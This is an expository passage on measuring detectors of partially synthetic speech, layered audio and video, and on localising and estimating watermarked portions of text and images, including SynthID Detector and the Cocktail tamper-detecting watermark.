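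Luong, Rimon and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Localization of Partially Fake Speech*, object that each EER is measured at its own threshold, which papers often don't report, while a detector in use needs a single threshold for all recordings. They tested the published version of CFPRF, a detector trained on PartialSpoof, on three datasets, including the Chinese dataset Half-Truth.

| 20 ms frames | EER | Threshold at EER | Precision at 0.5 | Recall at 0.5 |
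|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartialSpoof | 7.6% | 0.09 | 94.9% | 86.9% |
| LlamaPartialSpoof | 43.3% | 0.88 | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| Half-Truth | 27.6% | 0.97 | 24.6% | 99.3% |

A threshold of 0.09 worked on PartialSpoof but would flag nearly everything in Half-Truth. Even at 0.5, about three quarters of the flagged frames in Half-Truth are genuine.

Luong and colleagues therefore recommend precision, recall and F1 at a stated threshold. These measures can also mislead, because precision depends on which class counts as positive and on how common fake frames are. On PartialSpoof, CFPRF's precision is 95.2% for genuine frames but 88.8% for fake ones. The reported results imply that about 68% of the frames in LlamaPartialSpoof are fake, so a program that flagged every frame as fake would have a precision of 68%, not far below CFPRF's 72.5%. The EER doesn't depend on how common fake frames are, so it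 makes sense to report it together with precision and recall at a threshold chosen before the test.

An average over frames can also hide that a detector missed short edits. *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors that score each frame with detectors that score each phone (a single speech sound) or word. It also tested soft labels, which record the share of a frame that is synthetic. In the earlier example, the four 20-millisecond frames would have soft labels of 0.4, 1, 1 and 0.1.

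| Unit scored | EER on PartialSpoof | Edits under 100 ms found |
|---|---|---|
| Frame, yes-or-no label | 11.1% | 61.0% |
| Frame, soft label | 11.3% | 54.0% |
| Phone | 11.2% | 15.7% |
| Word | 12.5% | 11.7% |

The frame and phone detectors have almost the same equal error rate (EER), but the phone detector finds only about a quarter as many short edits. An inserted "not" may last longer than 100 milliseconds, but a change to a single consonant may not. Soft labels describe mixed frames more accurately but didn't improve the results here.

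To score whole edits, evaluators must decide how much of an edit a detector has to find. Kuhlmann, Werning and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Quality-Based Localization of Low-Quality Speech and Text-to-Speech Synthesis Artefacts*, ran a strong detector called BAM on PartialSpoof. A detection counted only if at least 70% of it lay inside true edits. BAM's F1 was 0.725 when detections had to cover at least 30% of an edit, but fell to 0.569 when they had to cover 50%, although the predictions had changed little, if at all.

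### Synthetic speech or signs of editing?

Every edit in PartialSpoof has a join, so a detector could score well by finding joins instead of synthetic speech. Su and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of edits to genuine recordings from 48 speakers. For each pair, they inserted 400 milliseconds of the same speaker's voice, taken once from another genuine recording and once from a synthetic one.

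A frame-based detector trained on PartialSpoof had a false positive rate of 2.9% on unedited recordings and 25.6% on the genuine insertions. It missed 9.0% of the synthetic ones. Adding both kinds of insertion, correctly labelled, to the training data reduced false positives on genuine insertions to 5.5% but raised misses to 22.3%.

The retrained detector isn't necessarily worse at recognising synthetic speech, because the trade-off depends on the threshold. With a threshold that flags 5% of genuine frames in PartialSpoof's development set, the extra training raised misses from 9.9% to 23.2%. With a stricter threshold that flags 1%, misses rose only from 33.9% to 35.0%, which could be chance, and the extra training still removed most of the false alarms caused by genuine insertions. The retrained detector was also better at ranking synthetic insertions above genuine ones, with an AUROC of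 0.935 compared with 0.905.

The 25.6% counts as an error under PartialSpoof's rule but not under the ADD 2023 rule, which treats pasted genuine speech as manipulated. PartialSpoof can't show whether a detector detects synthetic speech or the joins between segments, because its genuine recordings contain no joins.

### Voice and background at the same moment

Frame labels work only if each moment has one origin. If a real witness speaks over generated gunfire, dividing the timeline cannot separate the genuine sound from the synthetic. An any-part rule would label every frame spoofed and wrongly suggest that the testimony is fake, so each layer needs its own label.

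CompSpoofV2 is a dataset of more than 250,000 four-second clips, made for the 2026 contest ESDD2. Four of its five classes combine bona fide or spoofed speech with a bona fide or spoofed environment, and the fifth is "original". PC-Mix uses the same five classes for whole recordings, while MixedTruth has eight categories because it also allows for a missing layer.

| Recording | CompSpoofV2 and PC-Mix | MixedTruth |
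|---|---|---|
| Interview recorded on a real street | original | real speech, real background |
| Genuine studio voice with genuine street noise added | bona fide speech, bona fide environment | real speech, real background |
| Genuine voice with a generated crowd | bona fide speech, spoofed environment | real speech, synthetic background |
| Cloned voice with no background | no matching class | synthetic speech only |

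#### What "original" means

The first two rows contain no synthetic audio. "Original" means that one recording captured the voice and its surroundings together, so a mixture of two genuine sources does not count as original. That mixture is uniform in a test for synthetic sound but composite in a test of whether the layers belong together.

Both distinctions are useful. An investigator checking whether a witness was really on that street needs to tell the first recording from the second. A radio producer who adds genuine street noise to an interview hasn't used synthetic sound, so a rule against AI-generated audio shouldn't penalise the result. An evaluator who reduces the five classes to "real" and "fake" therefore has to state which label applies to mixtures of genuine sources.

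*Component-Level Ensemble Fusion for Speech and Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection* (Runewicz, Schäfer and Steinebach, 2026) explains that labels for the speech and environment layers exist only for mixed clips, not for original ones. Error rates for the layers may therefore be a poor measure of false alarms on ordinary recordings, the kind most users will submit.

#### Results from ESDD2

ESDD2 ranked teams by macro-F1 over the five classes. The winner scored 0.878, the runner-up, described in *EnvTriCascade* (2026), scored 0.827, and the organisers' baseline scored 0.633. A system gets no partial credit for getting only one layer right. If it judges the speech correctly in 90% of mixed clips and the environment correctly in 90%, and the errors are independent, it gets both right in only 81%.

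Runewicz and colleagues came fifth of 31 teams with a score of 0.783. Their system had the most difficulty detecting spoofed speech, with an equal error rate of 21.6% on the test set, compared with 12.6% for spoofed environments and 1.1% for telling original clips from mixtures. They chose among versions of the system using leaderboard results on an evaluation set with the same kinds of data as the test set, so it could perform worse on unfamiliar recordings.

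The baseline shows how large that drop can be. *Deepfake Audio Detection Using Self-supervised Fusion Representations* (Zaman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the baseline's F1 fell from 94.6% on validation clips, which came from the same sources as the training data, to 63.3% on the test set. Its EER for speech rose from 1.7% to 19.8%. Its EER for the environment was already 37.7% on the validation clips, which is hard to reconcile with an F1 of 94.6%, because a mixed clip can't be classified correctly unless its environment is judged correctly. The two figures were probably computed from different scores or different clips.

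#### MixedTruth

Zheng and colleagues built MixedTruth from about six million clips totalling 4,917 hours. Their detector, TruMix, predicts the presence and origin of each layer separately, then combines the predictions into one of the eight categories. It does not use the origin prediction when a layer is absent.

TruMix classified 86.9% of clips correctly, averaged over the categories, and 81.1% when both layers were present. A standard speech model with an eight-way output scored 63.4% and 48.4%. The paper's abstract reports a much higher figure, an AUROC of 98.5%, from testing each category separately against all the others. The 81.1% is a better guide to how often a verdict on a layered recording will be correct. Some errors, such as missing a quiet, genuine background, do not harm the speaker.

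Zheng and colleagues also compared TruMix with ten detectors of synthetic voices. They labelled a clip synthetic if either the voice or the background was synthetic, which puts the voice detectors at a disadvantage. For example, if a voice detector correctly classifies a real voice as real but the rain behind it is generated, the result counts as a miss. On clips with background, the best of the ten had an AUROC of 78.1%, compared with 95.6% for TruMix.

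A second test largely avoided this problem by using only clips whose layers were both real or both synthetic. The best voice detector reached 90.2% and TruMix 98.2%. The two tests used different samples, but the results suggest that much of the gap in the first test came from the labels rather than from background noise masking the evidence.

When the researchers split each clip into voice and background and ran the detectors on both, the AUROC fell for eight of the ten detectors. The best detector dropped from 90.2% to 76.7%. Separation software can remove traces of synthesis and add traces of its own.

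#### Layers that change over time

PC-Mix labels both the speech and background layers frame by frame. For example, a ten-second recording might have synthetic speech from seconds 2 to 4 and synthetic background from seconds 3 to 6.

| Time | Speech | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | bona fide | bona fide |
| 2–3 s | spoofed | bona fide |
| 3–4 s | spoofed | spoofed |
| 4–6 s | bona fide | spoofed |
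| 6–10 s | bona fide | bona fide |

The class for the whole recording is "spoofed speech, spoofed environment", although both layers are synthetic at the same time for only one second. The recording would get the same class if the synthetic stretches never overlapped.

Zhang and colleagues built the dataset by inserting real or generated sounds into background recordings, then adding these to speech from PartialSpoof. The dataset contains 126,586 clips, including naturally recorded originals. The researchers trained detectors for each layer and measured the EER on 160-millisecond frames.

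| Training and test | Speech | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on the layer alone | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Trained on the layer alone, tested on mixtures | 32.9% | 33.4% |
| Trained and tested on mixtures | 22.5% | 5.7% |
| Trained jointly on both layers and on spotting originals | 21.8% | 3.9% |

Training on mixtures solved most of the problem for background sounds, but the error for speech was still about twice as high as without background. A detector's result on clean speech is therefore a poor guide to how well it will find a synthetic word in a recording of a noisy street.

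The joint system assigned 85.1% of whole recordings to the right class, but its macro-F1 was only 54.3%. Nearly 90% of the speech clips in PartialSpoof contain some synthetic speech, so mixtures with wholly genuine speech are rare in PC-Mix. A system can do badly on them and still have high accuracy. Labelling the speech in these recordings as synthetic would falsely accuse the speaker.

The system distinguished original recordings from mixtures with an equal error rate (EER) of 0.4%. However, the originals came from different collections than the speech and backgrounds in the mixtures, so the system may have learned to recognise the collections. A fairer test would compare recordings made in one place with mixtures built from sounds recorded there with the same equipment.

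### Video with separate sound and picture

In a video, the picture is another layer that can be genuine or synthetic. A film dubbed with a cloned voice has synthetic sound and a genuine picture, while a real speech played over a re-animated face has genuine sound and a synthetic picture. As with voice and background, one label for the whole video can't distinguish these cases.

A paper by He and colleagues describes two large datasets of videos with short edits. In LAV-DF, software replaced important words with their antonyms. AV-Deepfake1M used ChatGPT to alter the transcripts by inserting and deleting words as well as replacing them. It has 286,721 real and 860,039 partly fake videos, and its successor, AV-Deepfake1M++, has more than two million samples.

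In contests based on these datasets, programs predict the start and end of each edit. Average precision (AP) is high when a program finds the edits with few false alarms. A prediction counts as correct only if its IoU reaches a set minimum, usually between 0.5 and 0.95. Suppose an edit lasts from 4.0 to 4.4 seconds and a program predicts 4.1 to 4.5. The overlap is 0.3 seconds and the combined extent is 0.5, so the IoU is 0.6. The prediction is correct if the minimum is 0.5 but wrong if it is 0.75, although both ends are off by only a tenth of a second. Strict minimums are much harder to meet on short edits, since the same error on a four-second edit would give an IoU of 0.95.

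Average recall (AR) measures how many edits a program finds when it can propose a fixed number of intervals, such as 5 or 100. It doesn't penalise wrong proposals, so a high AR at 100 may be of little use to someone who has to check all 100 proposals. Neither measure handles a simple cut well, because a cut has no duration, so its IoU with any predicted interval is 0. The evaluator has to mark a short stretch around the join, and its length affects the score.

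Start and end times alone don't show whether someone edited the sound, the picture or both. If only the sound changed, a program that flags the right moment because of an odd mouth movement would still get full credit. To check which edit the program detected, an evaluator would need separate times and separate predictions for sound and picture.

Comparing the layers can provide further evidence. *The First Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) notes that generated soundscapes often accompany manipulated video, and suggests checking whether sound and picture agree in timing and content. But a mismatch doesn't show which layer is synthetic, and an ordinary dubbed film can also fail the check.

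## What does a watermark test show when only part of the input is marked?

The detectors described so far look for traces that AI leaves by accident. A watermark is added deliberately, and anyone with the secret key can test a file for it. The test checks only for that particular mark. Text from a model that doesn't use the watermark is also unmarked, so the unmarked part of a document wasn't necessarily written by a human.

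### How a green-list watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every candidate before it chooses. In a green-list scheme, software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to pick a pseudo-random fraction γ of the vocabulary, the green list, and adds a small bonus to the scores of the tokens on it. It draws a new list for each token. A person writing without the key uses green tokens at the rate γ by chance, while the marked model uses them more often.

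Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, test for this mark by counting. If *G* of a text's *T* words are green, its z-score is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*).

The numerator is the number of green words above the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text. Suppose γ is 0.25 and a marked paragraph of 100 words contains 60 green ones. An unmarked paragraph of that length would contain 25 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so *z* is 35/4.3, or 8.1. The probability of finding 60 or more green words in 100 unmarked ones is less than one in a trillion. The test requires the key, but not the model or the prompt.

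### Dilution

Suppose a journalist pastes that paragraph into an article with 900 words of her own. The article should contain about 60 + 225 = 285 green words, compared with 250 expected by chance. The standard deviation is now 13.7, so *z* is only 2.6. About 6 in 1,000 unmarked articles of this length would score at least as high, so the score is weak evidence for an accusation.

To generalize this, let ε be the marked share and *g* the rate of green words in marked text. The expected number of green words is ε*Tg* + (1 − ε)*T*γ. Subtracting γ*T* leaves a surplus of ε*T*(*g* − γ), and dividing by the standard deviation gives

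expected *z* = ε(*g* − γ)√*T* / √(γ(1 − γ)).

If the marked share stays at 10%, longer documents are easier to flag, and the expected *z* reaches 4 at about 2,450 words. If the marked passage stays at 100 words while the article grows, the expected *z* falls, reaching 1.3 at 4,000 words. A low score for a long document is therefore poor evidence that it contains no marked passage.

The rate *g* also varies with the text. When a model quotes a statute or completes a standard line of code, often only one next word is plausible, so the bonus rarely changes the choice and *g* stays close to γ.

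### Searching for the marked passage

An evaluator who tested only the journalist's pasted paragraph would get the full 8.1. But the evaluator doesn't know where the paragraph is, so they have to test many windows, and each test could produce a false alarm. A 1,000-word article has 901 windows of 100 words. With a false positive rate of 1% per window, an unmarked article would produce about nine false alarms on average.

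A Bonferroni correction accounts for searching many windows by multiplying the best window's p-value by the number of windows searched. The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. If the evaluator tries every possible start and end, there are 500,500 windows. The pasted paragraph still passes easily, with a corrected p-value below one in a million. A marked 30-word sentence with 18 green words doesn't pass, because its p-value is about 1 in 20,000, and a search of half a million windows would be expected to find a score that high by chance. The correction is somewhat too strict, since overlapping windows are nearly the same test.

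Short windows also need an exact calculation. For the 30-word sentence, the usual normal approximation gives a p-value of about 1 in 200,000, which is a tenth of the exact value.

#### The copy-paste tests of 2023

Kirchenbauer and colleagues inserted marked passages from the language model LLaMA into human documents. In one of the harder settings, 10% of a 1,000-token document was marked, in three passages of 33 tokens each. WinMax, which searches for the span with the highest *z*-score, did much better than the ordinary *z*-score when only 10% of the text was marked. At low false positive rates, the watermark tests also outperformed three alternatives, including a search through a database of everything the model had written.

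The paper gives inconsistent results for an easier setting, in which 150 of a document's 600 tokens are marked. Its introduction reports an AUROC above 0.95, but its results section says the AUROC falls below 0.85 for the same length and share. The two figures may come from different detectors or different numbers of insertions, and neither is a safe baseline for newer methods.

#### Fewer windows

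Testing every span is slow. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts*, divide the text into windows of 32 tokens, then 64, then 128 and so on. Their method, the Geometric Cover Detector, relies on a proof that, in such a scheme, every marked passage contains a window at least a quarter as long as the passage. Since *z* grows with the square root of length, that window may have only half the *z* of the whole passage, but the search has far fewer tests to correct for.

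Zhao and colleagues tested 3,000-token documents in which 300 tokens were marked. The table shows their results for news text continued by LLaMA. In each row, both tests falsely flag the same share of unmarked documents.

| Watermark | Unmarked documents flagged | Found by whole-document test | Found by window search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list that changes with context | 3.4% | 60.2% | 91.2% |
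| One fixed green list | 0.2% | 0.6% | 87.4% |
| Gumbel-max (explained below) | 2.6% | 65.0% | 100% |

The false positives in the first row show that a correction for testing many windows can fail. The researchers set the FPR for each window at 0.001%. A search that starts with 32-token windows tries about 190 windows in 3,000 tokens, so it should flag at most about 0.2% of unmarked documents, but it flagged 3.4%.

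Repeated phrases are a likely cause. The same context always produces the same green list, so a phrase that happens to be green adds to the count every time it appears. The test for the fixed list counts each distinct token only once, and its false positives stayed well within the expected limit. An evaluator should therefore run the full search on unmarked documents and report how many it flags, instead of relying on the rate for one window.

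#### Outlining the passage

Zhao and colleagues also measured how accurately each method located the marked tokens. All four methods in the table detected the mark in 99% of the marked documents.

| Method | IoU | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|
| WinMax, 1-token setting | 0.980 | 3,644 |
| WinMax, 100-token setting | 0.791 | 33.9 |
| Geometric Cover Detector | 0.387 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive Online Locator | 0.718 | 2.2 |

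The Adaptive Online Locator averages the scores of neighbouring tokens and marks the places where the average is high. If it marked nothing outside the passage, an IoU of 0.718 would mean it found about 215 of the 300 tokens. WinMax was nearly perfect but took an hour per document, which might be acceptable for one disputed contract but not for screening thousands of essays.

#### Scattered passages

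*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark from Meta and a detection method that searches for several marked regions at once. The researchers placed a 400-token marked answer in Wikipedia text of increasing length. Beyond about 4,000 tokens, tests of the whole document were no longer significant at the 1% level, but the search still gave a p-value below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens, when only 3.3% of the text was marked. The researchers chose generation settings that strengthen the mark, so the search would probably do worse on more predictable text.

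They then divided the 400 tokens among several places in an 8,000-token document. The search succeeded with up to three fragments but became much weaker with five fragments of 80 tokens, because the correction to the p-value grows with the number of ways to choose the windows. By the paper's formula, the search has about 640 candidate windows. The correction multiplies the p-value by about 1,900 if the search reports the single best window, by about 650 million if it combines three, and by about 13 trillion if it combines five.

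Once the search finds marked text in a document, TextSeal drops these corrections and highlights individual tokens by smoothing their scores. The controlled error rate therefore applies to the claim that the document contains marked text, not to each highlighted sentence. A teacher who wanted to penalise a student for one highlighted sentence would need to test that sentence separately.

*Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) helps explain this gap by proving that finding the marked tokens is strictly harder than detecting that some exist. It also proves that rules which judge each token separately can't reliably classify every token, and notes that marked text often comes in blocks, a pattern that methods using token order can exploit. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025), for example, treats each marked passage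 as an interval with a start and an end, instead of searching for unrelated points of change.

A document can also contain text from several models, each with its own watermark. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025) leaves this case to future work, since each watermark would need its own key and its own search.

Bevendorff and colleagues describe a watermarking task that PAN introduced in 2026. Participants' software embeds a mark in an existing text, the organisers alter the text in undisclosed ways, and the software then checks for the mark. The criteria are how inconspicuous the mark is and how well it survives, so the task doesn't test whether a program can find which part of a text is marked. Their overview was published before the contest and contains no scores.

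### Can a test measure how much is marked?

A university that allowed up to 10% AI text in an essay would need to know what share of the essay is watermarked, not just whether it contains a watermark. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, prove that this share can't be determined from the scores of a green-list test.

Suppose 35% of the words in a 1,000-word essay are green and γ is 0.25. The z-score is 7.3, which is strong evidence that the essay contains marked text. But several combinations of marked and unmarked text produce the same 35%.

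| Marked share ε | Green rate *g* in marked text | Green words in the whole essay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.15 + 0.20 = 35% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.225 + 0.125 = 35% |
| 100% | 0.35 | 35% |

The count gives an estimate of only the product ε(*g* − γ), which is 0.10 in every row. A longer essay would make that estimate more precise but would not separate the two factors. Common statistical methods, such as maximum likelihood, still produce an estimate of ε, but Li and colleagues show that it remains biased however much text is used.

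The count does give a lower limit for ε of 0.10/0.75, or about 13%, apart from sampling error, because *g* can't be more than 1. An evaluator who knew *g* could also solve for ε. But *g* depends on the model's probabilities for each word, and so on the prompt, which the evaluator usually doesn't have.

The proof assumes that every word in the text has the same chance of being marked, and it doesn't use word order. It doesn't rule out measuring a pasted block, because a window search can find the block's ends and count the words between them. The result matters most when marked and unmarked words are mixed throughout, as in an essay revised line by line.

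#### Watermarks that allow an estimate

The Gumbel-max scheme uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate token a pseudo-random number *R* between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the highest *R*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the model's probability for that token. On average over the random numbers, this picks each token with its original probability, but the chosen tokens tend to have a high *R*. In unmarked text, *R* is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

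This makes very low values informative, because few of them come from marked words. In 1,000 unmarked words, about 100 should have an *R* below 0.1. If an essay of that length has only 80, a simple estimate is that 20% of it is marked, though chance alone would typically move this estimate by about 9 percentage points. Some marked words also have low values. For example, when the model chooses between two equally likely words, *R* is below 0.1 for 1% of marked words, compared with 10% of unmarked words.

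Li and colleagues improve on this by using all the values of *R* and comparing them with marked text from a similar model. Their method also works for the inverse-transform watermark, which likewise gives each word a continuous score rather than a "green" or "not green" label. The theory requires the model to have at least some uncertainty about every word, since a word can't carry a mark if the model has only one option. The improved estimate also requires the comparison text to resemble the marked part of the essay.

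The researchers tested the method on 500 news texts, each with 500 new tokens from the older model OPT-1.3B. The table shows the average error in percentage points for the Gumbel-max watermark. A lower temperature makes a model choose more predictable words.

| Temperature | Improved estimate | Averaging token-by-token labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 25.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 12.3 |

The very small errors probably come from pooling all 500 texts, since a single 500-token essay has too few scores for such precision. They are better evidence of how accurately the method estimates the average marked share in a large collection than of how accurately it estimates the share in one student's essay.

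The estimate also measures the share of scores left intact, which can be lower than the share of words that came from the model. Each score depends on a word and the words just before it, so changing one word damages several scores. Suppose the scheme uses the three preceding words and a student replaces every tenth word of a marked essay. Each replacement damages four scores, so only 60% remain intact, although the model wrote 90% of the words. A rule that limits AI text to a given percentage would need to state whether the percentage refers to words or intact scores.

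### Marked regions in images

Many image watermarks spread one signal over the whole picture, and their detectors return one result for all of it, so they have a dilution problem too. In *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) train two neural networks that work pixel by pixel. The embedder adds a faint pattern that encodes a 32-bit message, which could identify a generator or an owner. For each pixel, the extractor outputs a score for the presence of the mark and a separate estimate of the 32 bits.

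Pixels that score above a set threshold form a map of the marked area. The whole picture counts as marked if the map covers at least a minimum share of it, which the user chooses. The researchers used 7% in their main tests. At that setting, a picture with a marked car covering 4% of it would count as unmarked, even if the map outlined the car perfectly.

The software reads several messages by grouping marked pixels whose messages are nearly identical. In the researchers' tests, pixels counted as neighbours if their messages differed by at most one bit, and a group needed at least 1,000 pixels, about 1.5% of a 256 × 256 image. The grouping doesn't require knowing the number of messages in advance. A collage of pictures from three generators could produce three regions with three different messages, if all three generators used this watermark.

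Sander and colleagues placed up to five watermark messages in separate squares of a picture, each covering 10% of it. After they flipped the picture horizontally and changed its contrast, the software still read more than 95% of the bits correctly, and its map of the marked areas had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.85. The software failed when they also applied JPEG compression, which most pictures shared online have been through.

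The bit accuracy covers only the messages the software found, so a message it missed entirely doesn't lower the score. Even at 95% bit accuracy, the software would read all 32 bits correctly only about 19% of the time if errors were independent, so it might have to match each reading to the closest message on a list.

#### The 2026 benchmark

In *What Breaks Local Watermarks?*, Yao, Poór and colleagues (2026) tested five image watermarking methods under 55 transformations. They marked one region in each of 800 pictures, covering 11% of the picture on average. Two of the methods, Watermark Anything and MaskWM, are designed for marking regions. The other three are designed to mark the whole picture, so the researchers restricted their marks to one region.

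The messages range from 32 to 256 bits, and a bit accuracy of about 60% is less likely to occur by chance in a longer message. Random guessing gets at least 19 of 32 bits right about 19% of the time, but at least 154 of 256 bits right only about 0.07% of the time. Yao and colleagues therefore report an evidence score, which is −log₁₀ of the probability that guessing would do at least as well. A score of 3 means a probability of 1 in 1,000.

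On unaltered pictures, the average score was 17.1 for MaskWM, 6.7 for PixelSeal (one of the adapted methods) and 3.4 for Watermark Anything. MaskWM was also the only method whose average stayed above 3 for every type of signal distortion, such as noise, blur and compression. It scored lower on small regions. On one dataset, its average score after the transformations was 3.8 for regions covering less than 3% of the picture and 9.7 for those covering 40% or more.

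The comparison may be unfair to Watermark Anything because its mark was much fainter. Its pictures had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 62.5 decibels, compared with 49.5 for MaskWM, which means MaskWM's average squared change to the pixels was about twenty times as large. In its developers' tests, Watermark Anything had a ratio of about 38 decibels with the whole picture marked. Restricting a mark of that strength to 11% of the picture would raise the ratio to about 48, so the benchmark seems to have used a considerably weaker mark. A fairer test would make the two methods' marks equally visible.

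#### Edits outside the marked region

Generative edits could destroy the message even when they targeted another part of the picture. When Stable Diffusion inpainted a region chosen without regard to the mark, MaskWM's evidence score fell to nearly 0, even when the edit was farther away. The score returned to between 14.6 and 17.5 when the researchers restored the original pixels outside the edited region, so re-rendering the background had erased the message. If someone uses such a tool to replace the sky in a picture with a marked car, the missing message doesn't show that the car was never marked.

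#### Finding the region without the message

The message and the map of the marked region can also fail separately, as these results for MaskWM show.

| Change to the picture | Evidence score for the message | IoU of the map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 0.90 |
| Flipped vertically | below 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Marked region inpainted | below 1 | 0.78 |
| Marked region replaced with part of another picture | below 1 | 0.67 |

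Yao and colleagues conclude that a program can locate a watermark it can't read. That is convincing for the flipped picture, where the marked pixels are still present. In the last two rows, the edit replaced those pixels, but the ground truth still counts the region as marked, so a program that correctly found no mark there would get an IoU of 0.

Watermark Anything's results are even harder to interpret as evidence that it locates the watermark. Its IoU rose from 0.29 on unaltered pictures to 0.91 after the marked region was inpainted, so its map may have been responding to the edit rather than the watermark. An evaluator could test this by making the same edits to pictures that never had a watermark.

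### SynthID Detector

Google marks the output of its generators with SynthID watermarks. In May 2025 it announced SynthID Detector, a portal that checks uploaded text, images, audio and video for these marks. According to the announcement, the portal highlights the portions most likely to be marked, such as segments of an audio track or areas of an image. The announcement gave no false positive rate for these highlights and no measure of how closely they match the marked portions. An unhighlighted portion could be human work, the output of another company's generator, or Google output that lost its mark in editing.

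Comparisons by other researchers don't measure how accurately Google's portal highlights part of a file. In the *TextSeal* experiments, Sander and colleagues found SynthID's text watermark harder to detect than their own, but they work for a competitor and ran a simple statistical test on whole answers. They rejected SynthID's other published test, which estimates the probability that a text is marked, because it has no controlled false positive rate and can't be combined with their window search. Measuring the portal's accuracy would require running files with known marked and unmarked portions through it.

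## What do watermarks, provenance records and public labels say after editing?

Even a portal that outlined every watermarked passage perfectly would show only where the watermark is, not whether the words are still the model's or whether they are true. Suppose a language model with a watermark writes a 400-word article about a bridge and gets the opening year wrong, and an editor then corrects it. The outline wouldn't show that the editor supplied the year or that it is now correct.

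| Claim | Model's draft | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution: a marked model wrote some of this | true | true |
| Integrity: this is exactly what the model produced | true | false |
| Truth: what the article states is correct | false | true |

Designers usually want a watermark to be robust, meaning that it survives editing, so that people can't hide a model's contribution by changing a few words. Robustness makes a watermark better evidence of contribution but worse evidence of integrity. In a green-list scheme where each list depends on the three preceding words, correcting the year affects the scores of at most four words. With the green rates used earlier (60% in marked text, 25% by chance), the expected z-score falls only from 16.2 to 16.0. The score therefore can't show whether anybody has edited the text, even if an edit has changed its meaning.

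### Edited or falsely attributed?

Researchers disagree about how to classify a watermarked text that has been edited. If the detector still finds the mark, that is a success in a test of robustness but can be a failure in a test of spoofing, which means passing a text off as a particular model's output. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) counts a marked text with a few substituted words as one type of spoofing, alongside text forged from scratch. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also discusses such edits as spoofing, but its detector labels the result "tampered" and still attributes it to the model.

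Forging a watermarked text and editing a genuine one cause similar harms. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that spoofed text can damage a provider's reputation and, if the watermark identifies users, incriminate an innocent person. But the watermark on an edited text still correctly indicates that the model contributed to it, unlike the watermark on a forged text.

Forgeries learned from samples and edited genuine texts also leave different evidence. Forgers who learn a watermark from samples imitate it best in word sequences that were common in those samples. Gloaguen and colleagues test for this pattern, after adjusting for the weaker mark in predictable phrases. Their test would probably not catch a genuine text with a few edits, because most of its marks were made with the real key.

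It is hard to say how much editing turns one category into the other. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. A rule based on meaning would match what providers object to, but applying it requires the original text. A rule based on intent would distinguish the editor's correction from a malicious change, but the finished text doesn't show intent.

Much of the dispute goes away if the detector's report states which claim it supports. After the editor's correction, it is still true that a marked model contributed to the text, but no longer true that the model produced this sentence. A teacher checking for AI use may need to know only that a model contributed, but a company accused of publishing a harmful sentence needs to know whether its model produced that sentence.

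### Pairing a robust signal with a fragile one

In August 2026, Feng and colleagues proposed Cocktail, a watermark that addresses contribution and integrity separately. Every token carries two signals, each with its own key. The robust signal depends on the token and the one before it, so changing a word affects it only briefly, while the fragile signal depends on all the preceding text, so the same change disrupts it from that point on.

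To embed the two signals, the software adjusts the model's probabilities for each token in 30 rounds, divided between the signals. On average over the random lists, a token keeps its original probability, so the watermark shouldn't make the writing worse. The detector calculates a z-score for each signal. It labels the text "intact" if both scores are high, "tampered" if only the robust score is high, and "no watermark" if the robust score is low. It needs both scores because a low fragile score alone could mean either that somebody edited the text or that it never had a watermark.

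Feng and colleagues tested each watermark with two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-4B, and two sets of prompts, generating 500 texts for each combination. The results here are for news text from Llama. The thresholds allow the detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts as marked and 1% of intact texts as tampered.

| Watermark | Mark found after paraphrasing | Reversed sentiment detected | Random substitutions detected |
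|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram (one fixed green list) | 98.2% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| SynthID | 91.2% | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Cocktail, equal rounds | 82.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Cocktail, four robust rounds per fragile one | 92.4% | 97.2% | 89.5% |

In every test, Cocktail detected at least 89.5% of tampered texts, while the four single-signal watermarks each detected at most 23.1%. The gap is unsurprising, because the only signal in those watermarks is meant to survive edits. The paper overstates Cocktail's performance when it reports more than 92% recall on both goals. In one setting, the version with equal rounds found the mark in only 78.9% of paraphrased texts.

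Bileve, an earlier scheme that combines a statistical signal with a digital signature, is a closer rival to Cocktail. In the researchers' test, its signature failed on 91.1% of unedited texts. The signature covers the tokens, and splitting the finished text into tokens again doesn't always give the same ones. Cocktail avoids this by using the text itself and ignoring differences in spacing, capital letters, invisible characters and lookalike letters.

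Feng and colleagues tested random substitution by replacing 5% or 10% of the tokens and scoring the first 300, which makes the edits easier to detect than many real ones. At 5%, about 15 replacements are scattered over the 300 tokens. The first comes after about 19 tokens on average, so almost the whole text loses the fragile signal. Changing one word halfway through leaves that signal intact in the first half, and the score falls by only about half. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an edit near the end affects only the last part of the signal. Their results therefore don't show how often Cocktail would detect a single corrected year.

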